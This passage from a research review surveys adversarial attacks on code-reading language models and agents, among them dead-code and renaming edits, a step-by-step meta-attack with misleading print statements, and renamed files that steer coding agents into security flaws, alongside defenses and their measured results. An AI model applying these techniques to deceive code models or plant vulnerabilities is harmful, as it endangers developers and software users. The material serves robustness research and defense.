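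A developer who can train the model has more control over when it abstains. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, trained a model that predicts the types of values in a program and gives each prediction a certainty score. It abstains when the score is below a threshold, which the developer can raise or lower. They also trained it on modified programs, so that it would either predict the right type or abstain. The "I don't know" prompt has no such threshold, and its results varied widely across models. GPT-4 never abstained, and CodeLlama abstained most of the time even on clean code.

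### Would ordinary software do as well?

Zhang and colleagues did not compare their prompts with ordinary software that cleans up code before the model reads it. In normally formatted Python, a short program could delete every "if false" block and every print statement. It would also remove print statements that belong in the function, but the handwritten prompt carries the same risk. An attacker could respond by hiding dead code behind a more complicated condition, and Yefet and colleagues point out that no program can detect unreachable code in every case.

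Renaming is harder to undo because the original names are gone. Replacing every variable name with the same placeholder makes renaming useless to the attacker but also removes information that helps the model. Yefet and colleagues tried this on code2vec, a small model that names Java methods. This defense stopped their attacks completely, but the model's F1 score on clean code fell from 100 to about 80. A milder filter replaced only the variable name that fitted worst with the rest of the code, and only if it stood out enough. This kept F1 at about 98, and the model withstood 74% of renaming attacks and 97% of dead-code attacks, up from 6% and 23%.

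Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, go further and convert every program to a standard form during training and use. If the original and perturbed versions have the same standard form, the model receives identical input and the attack cannot affect its answer. None of the prompts can guarantee this. The guarantee covers only the kinds of edit the defender has listed, but Zhang and colleagues also assume the defender knows them.

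Wang and colleagues retrain the model on code in the standard form. Outsiders cannot do this with GPT-4's own parameters, but they could convert the test function and the examples in the prompt to that form before sending them. For the 2023 attack, software could remove the insertions, and a prompt would only have to undo the renamings. Comparing this combination with PAMP would show how much of the cleaning needs a language model.

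## Do the findings hold for other attacks and later models?

Zhang and colleagues designed their 2023 prompts to counter one attack. In the 2024 version of the study, they tested the same prompts against a second, the meta-attack. For this one, the attacker needs only a language model and the function's correct name, not a small model or gradients.

1. The attacker asks the language model for a word that means the opposite of the correct name.
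2. The attacker gives the function this opposite name and inserts print statements at random places, each with a blank for the printed text.
3. The language model fills in the blanks. Since it sees the wrong name, it is likely to choose text that suits the opposite purpose.
4. The attacker deletes the wrong name and gives the function to the target model to name.

In a hypothetical example, a function that opens a connection might be named "close", and a blank might then become "connection closed". The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, with one or five print statements.

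| Defense | GPT-3.5, one print | GPT-3.5, five prints | GPT-4, one print | GPT-4, five prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.69 | 50.91 | 18.66 | 21.94 |
| FSD | 31.14 | 43.33 | 14.93 | 8.81 |
| InvD, handwritten | 36.90 | 41.68 | 11.79 | 12.69 |
| InvD with EBMP | 27.35 | 38.88 | 12.84 | 17.91 |
| InvD with PAMP | 33.94 | 40.69 | 12.99 | 22.24 |

One print statement was more effective against GPT-3.5 than the transfer attack, which could make five edits and reached 29.49%. On GPT-4's 670 functions, five print statements caused 147 errors and the transfer attack caused 141. The two attacks choose their additions in very different ways but had almost the same effect, as one would expect if any clutter of that size made about a fifth of GPT-4's correct answers wrong. Neither experiment tested this with random additions.

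PAMP, the best prompt against the transfer attack, did not protect GPT-4 against five print statements. GPT-4 made two more errors with PAMP than without it, even though PAMP includes an instruction to remove added print statements. The word "added" may be part of the problem. A statement that prints "pspace" is clearly out of place, but five messages that all suit one purpose could look like part of the function. The handwritten prompt mentions print statements without the word "added", and it cut GPT-4's rate to 12.69%. However, PAMP did slightly better than the handwritten prompt on GPT-3.5, so this explanation fits only the GPT-4 results.

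FSD did best on GPT-4 with five print statements, where the attack still succeeded 8.81% of the time. That is close to the 8.06% of clean functions that GPT-4 gets wrong with the same defense. With only one inserted statement, the attack success rate was higher, at 14.93%. Zhang and colleagues write that five insertions always succeed more often than one, but their table shows the opposite here. They do not say which attack produced the perturbed examples in the FSD prompt. If it was the meta-attack, FSD had an advantage over the other prompts.

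### Clutter or misleading text?

An inserted statement could mislead a model simply because it is extra code, or because its words suggest something false about the program. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of change on 17 models. For each of 1,279 questions, a model had to give either the output of a short Python program or an input that would produce a given output. The researchers did not optimize any of the changes against a model.

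The models lost an average of 23.2% of their accuracy at predicting outputs. In an earlier version of the paper, Lam and colleagues list the average loss for each kind of change when the models answer without writing out their reasoning.

| Change to the program | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite conditions in a more complicated form | 1.63 |
| Replace names with placeholders | 4.56 |
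| Add junk code, such as branches that never run | 6.46 |
| Add a plausible but wrong hint about the result | 11.11 |
| Add misleading print statements | 13.28 |
| Add misleading comments | 13.47 |

The junk code results show that clutter can lower large models' scores even when nobody has optimized it. The loss is not comparable with an attack success rate, which ignores wrong answers that become right. Misleading print statements lowered scores about twice as much as junk code, although they do not affect the program's return value. Lam and colleagues did not match the amounts of inserted material, so quantity may explain some of the difference, but a more likely reason is that models treat words in a program as evidence of what it does. The renaming results support this explanation. Renaming lowered scores by 8.20 points on human-written programs with meaningful function names, but by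 2.38 points on synthetic programs in which every function was already called "f".

Lam and colleagues report that misleading text sometimes distracts a model from the code, and that sometimes the model generates a justification for a false hint. The harm also depends on the task. When the models had to find a suitable input, misleading comments and print statements did no harm on average, because many inputs were acceptable and the messages often suggested a shortcut to one of them. This does not apply to function naming, where only one name counts as correct. Relying on words also makes sense in that task, because programmers choose names to describe a purpose.

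Reasoning step by step reduced the average loss from 23.2% to 13.8%. The 2023 study required one-word answers, so its attack success rates may overstate the risk for a model that can reason first. Three models trained to reason at length, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were much more robust in the earlier version's tests. Misleading print statements lowered their scores by at most 3.55 points, and all the structural changes together by at most 1.75. Wrong hints were harder for them and often doubled or tripled the number of tokens they used. Even with its reasoning effort set high, o3-mini lost 28 points to such hints on programs written by people, while DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one. QwQ-32B produced more than 32,000 tokens on four of the 479 questions about those programs. In the one Lam and colleagues analyze in detail, it found the right answer early, kept reconsidering it because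 of the hint, and ended by repeating "Hmm".

Unoptimized changes can also cause errors in models that write code. In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) show a model writing an incorrect program after a one-letter change to the requested function's name. Peng and colleagues, who include four of the 2023 authors, presented a poster on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o that used changes such as altered capitalization and spacing. Combining several kinds of change was only marginally more effective overall than using one, though some combinations exploited separate weaknesses. *MutEval* (2026) found that changing the written request lowered the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by 8% to 18%, while changing the accompanying code reduced that share to between 21% and 32%, less than half its original level.

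### Transfer among newer models

Later attacks have transferred to newer models, but none repeats the 2023 set-up. *Vulnerable Code Search* comes closest, because it also uses gradients from a small model to compute its edits. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025) and *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) use language models to develop the edits.

| Attack | Source of the edits | Task of the target model | Attacker's goal |
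|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 transfer attack | seq2seq, with gradients | Name a function | Any wrong name |
| Code search | CodeT5+, a small code model, with gradients | Find the function that fits a description | Selection of an irrelevant function |
| Familiar patterns | GPT-4o, by repeated queries | Predict a program's output | A chosen misreading of the program |
| Coding agents | A coding agent, by trial runs | Complete an unfinished file | A chosen security flaw |

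The code search attack only renames identifiers. In the test on large language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro received a description and a set of functions, and had to pick the matching function. The attacker had altered two of the irrelevant functions. GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy across five programming languages fell from 94.6% to 77.0%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's fell from 95.0% to 78.0%.

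*Vulnerable Code Search* also reports results for the attack with one part removed. The averages below are calculated from the accuracies for the five languages.

| Version of the attack | GPT-5.4-mini, points lost | Gemini-3.1-Pro, points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 17.6 | 17.0 |
| No gradients | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| No preference for words close to the description | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| No rule that new names keep the old naming style | 4.2 | 3.6 |

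Gradients from the small model add six or seven points, so some of the information they provide about CodeT5+ also applies to much larger models. This is better evidence of transfer than the 2023 study offers, because it comes from comparing the attack with and without gradients. But more than half of the damage remains without gradients, so an attacker can cause much of it by borrowing words from the description.

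The last row may be more relevant to the 2023 attack. Without the style rule, the search produced incoherent names that still fooled models that only measure similarity, but GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro recovered most of their accuracy. The 2023 attack also had no such rule and inserted words like "pspace" and "evoked", so newer language models might resist it better than GPT-4 did. This is only a guess, because a decoy in a search must look convincing to be chosen, whereas the 2023 attacker succeeds with any wrong name.

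Bernstein and colleagues instead exploit models' tendency to treat well-known algorithms as correct. They introduce a small error into such an algorithm, insert the altered algorithm into a program, and make a branch depend on its result. The program behaves as before, but a model that misses the error will follow the wrong branch. They inserted ten such patterns into 50 programs and tested each model ten times on every combination. As a control, they inserted the same algorithms without the error.

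| Model | Correct on original programs (%) | Correct with the intact algorithm (%) | Correct with the faulty algorithm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 93.5 | 8.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3 | 77.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2 | 88.2 | 24.1 |

GPT-4o scored low partly because Bernstein and colleagues selected patterns that had already fooled it. They did not use the other two models in the selection, but those models' scores fell almost as far. The control shows that the extra code alone does little harm. Names are not the main cause either. When they replaced every name in the faulty algorithms with random characters, the models' accuracy rose only from 11.7% to 18.9%. Models can evidently rely on familiar structure, as well as familiar words, instead of reading the details.

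Chang and colleagues studied agents that complete unfinished Python files. Their attacker renames variables, functions and parameters so that an insecure completion looks like the project's normal practice. With one underlying model, Qwen-3.5-27B, the attacker's chosen flaw appeared in an average of 31.1% of completions across six agents, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral names.

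The corresponding figure for unaltered files is zero because Chang and colleagues kept only files for which ten attempts had produced no such flaw, so neutral names are the better baseline. Selection may also explain part of the attack's lead, since the attacker releases a renamed file only after it has produced the flaw in a trial run.

The renamed files also worked on models other than the one used to prepare them. For one type of flaw, which lets outsiders run commands on a computer, Chang and colleagues tried 261 combinations of an agent, a source model used to prepare the files, and a different target model. The flaw appeared at least once in 171 of them, but the success rate in many combinations was small or zero. In 68 combinations, however, the files worked better on the target than on the source. The edits that work best on one model will not necessarily work best on another.

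### Warnings and retraining

Prompts have been less effective against these attacks than PAMP was against the 2023 one. Bernstein and colleagues gave the models a warning that explained the attack, included an example and told them to check the logic. Average accuracy on the faulty patterns was 16.7% both with and without the warning. Chang and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent to avoid security flaws. Across 30 combinations of agent and model, the attack's average success rate fell only from 22.3% to 19.2%, and its success rate rose in 15 of them.

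PAMP had an easier task than a general reminder about security, because it listed the kinds of edit to reverse and most of the words in the 2023 attack had nothing to do with the program. A general reminder does not identify anything to remove, and an agent has no reason to distrust a plausible variable name. PAMP failed against five meaningful print statements, which fits this pattern, but FSD succeeded in the same test, so a prompt can sometimes work against meaningful text.

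Instructions may help more when the model reasons before answering. In the earlier version of *CodeCrash*, Lam and colleagues told three models to ignore comments. When DeepSeek-V3 answered directly, this raised its accuracy on programs with misleading comments only from 39.74% to 41.75%. When it reasoned step by step, the same instruction raised accuracy from 70.15% to 82.05%, still below its 92.07% on unaltered programs. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B gained less. These results are a reason to try the two-step form of InvD against the meta-attack.

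Bernstein and colleagues tried their patterns on three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models also recognized most of the faulty algorithms, and only a small subset of the patterns still worked, but one of those cut the models' average accuracy from 100% to 13%.

Larger models seem to hold up somewhat better. In *CodeCrash*, the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters lost about 23% of its accuracy on a weighted average of the changes, and the one with 405 billion lost about 16%. Among general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, the loss was 38% for the one with 7 billion parameters and 23% for the one with 72 billion. But the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro lost slightly more than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Size also did not protect the search models in *Vulnerable Code Search*, where edits computed on CodeT5+ ruined the rankings of a model about 60 times larger.

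For the coding agents, scanning the finished code should work better than a warning. Chang and colleagues counted an attack as successful when either of two standard security scanners flagged the finished code, so running the same scanners on everything the agent writes would catch every success in their tables. Scanning the renamed files beforehand does not help, because they contain no flaw yet.

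Developers who control a model's parameters can also retrain it, an option Zhang and colleagues had set aside as requiring too many resources. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) produced 198 retrained versions of six models, using programming task descriptions that contained typing errors, synonyms and rephrasings. This training usually reduced the performance loss caused by perturbations by around 4% to 6%, but it also lowered performance by about 1% to 3% compared with training on clean descriptions. Because they never perturbed the code itself, this modest gain may not extend to dead code or misleading print statements.

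*Vulnerable Code Search* tests retraining as a defense against changes to code. Training CodeT5+ only to resist the attack made it much harder to fool, but the share of queries with the right function in the top five results fell from 88.0% to 42.6%. A mixed form of training kept that share at 89.4%. It also reduced how much the original attack raised the similarity between a query and an irrelevant function, from 39.90 points on a 100-point scale to 4.00. But when the attacker computed new edits on the retrained model, the increase was 34.70 points. Keeping the retrained model's parameters secret would make such edits harder to compute. An attacker could still compute edits on another model, though those computed on a second search model, OASIS, raised the similarity by only 4.42 points.
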